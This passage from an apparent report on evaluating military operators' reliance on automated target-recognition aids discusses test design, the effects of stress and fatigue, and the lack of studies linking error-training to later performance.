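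To judge reliance fairly, testers should compare conditions that the operator could have recognized, such as dusk, long range or a partly hidden target. Looking only at cases where the aid was wrong makes an operator seem foolish for accepting a wrong label that the aid gave 95 percent confidence, even if such labels are right 95 percent of the time and the picture gave no warning.

Asking operators how confident they are after every decision interrupts the task and may make them more careful. Testers could instead ask after a random sample of decisions, and compare these operators' performance with that of a group that is never asked.

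### Why good test results may not hold in combat

People behave differently when they know they are being tested. Wilson and colleagues told their drone operators that trying out the new aid was part of the mission and asked them to verify each alert. The Australian cadets heard about the limits of automated target recognition before they started. Both instructions were reasonable, but an operator in combat may get no reminder that the next label could be wrong. To reduce the effect, testers can hide a few errors in an exercise that is officially about something else, such as navigation.

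No lives are at stake in an exercise, and time pressure is usually mild. In their report on Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues write that time pressure, workload and stress can either worsen automation bias or reduce it, so testers can't allow for the difference by assuming that stress always makes people rely on the aid more.

The effect of tiredness is similarly hard to predict. Wilson and colleagues' volunteers took part in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Compared with the others, the most tired operators trusted the accurate aid more and the inaccurate one less, so fatigue seemed to make them more sensitive to the aid's quality. This is encouraging, but dividing 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves only a few in each group. The finding also concerns the operators' trust, which may not match their behavior.

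Evaluators can make exercises more demanding by running them at night, adding radio traffic and shortening the time for each decision. If operators catch fewer of the aid's errors as the pressure rises, their scores in a quiet classroom probably overstate how well they would do in combat. Evaluators can only extrapolate to conditions harder than the most demanding exercise. Combat logs could eventually help, but it is often unclear after a strike what was there, and the logs omit errors that nobody discovers.

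### How much of the chain has been tested

No public study of a learned weapon system appears to have shown that training operators on the aid's errors leads to fewer mistakes with the real aid months later. The Berlin experiments tested whether seeing failures changes behavior, but they used students and a simulated spacecraft. The military studies in the table tested people with simulated aids and did not compare training courses. None of these studies followed participants into live exercises or checked whether their confidence matched their performance there. Armed forces may have done such work in secret.

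Testing the first link would be inexpensive because the Army already has a simulator that can vary a target aid's accuracy and record how drone operators respond to it. Researchers could give half the operators practice with the aid's errors and the other half the same hours of practice without them, then publish how often each group accepted correct alerts and rejected wrong ones. Testing the later links will cost far more because it requires a real aid, a range and several months.
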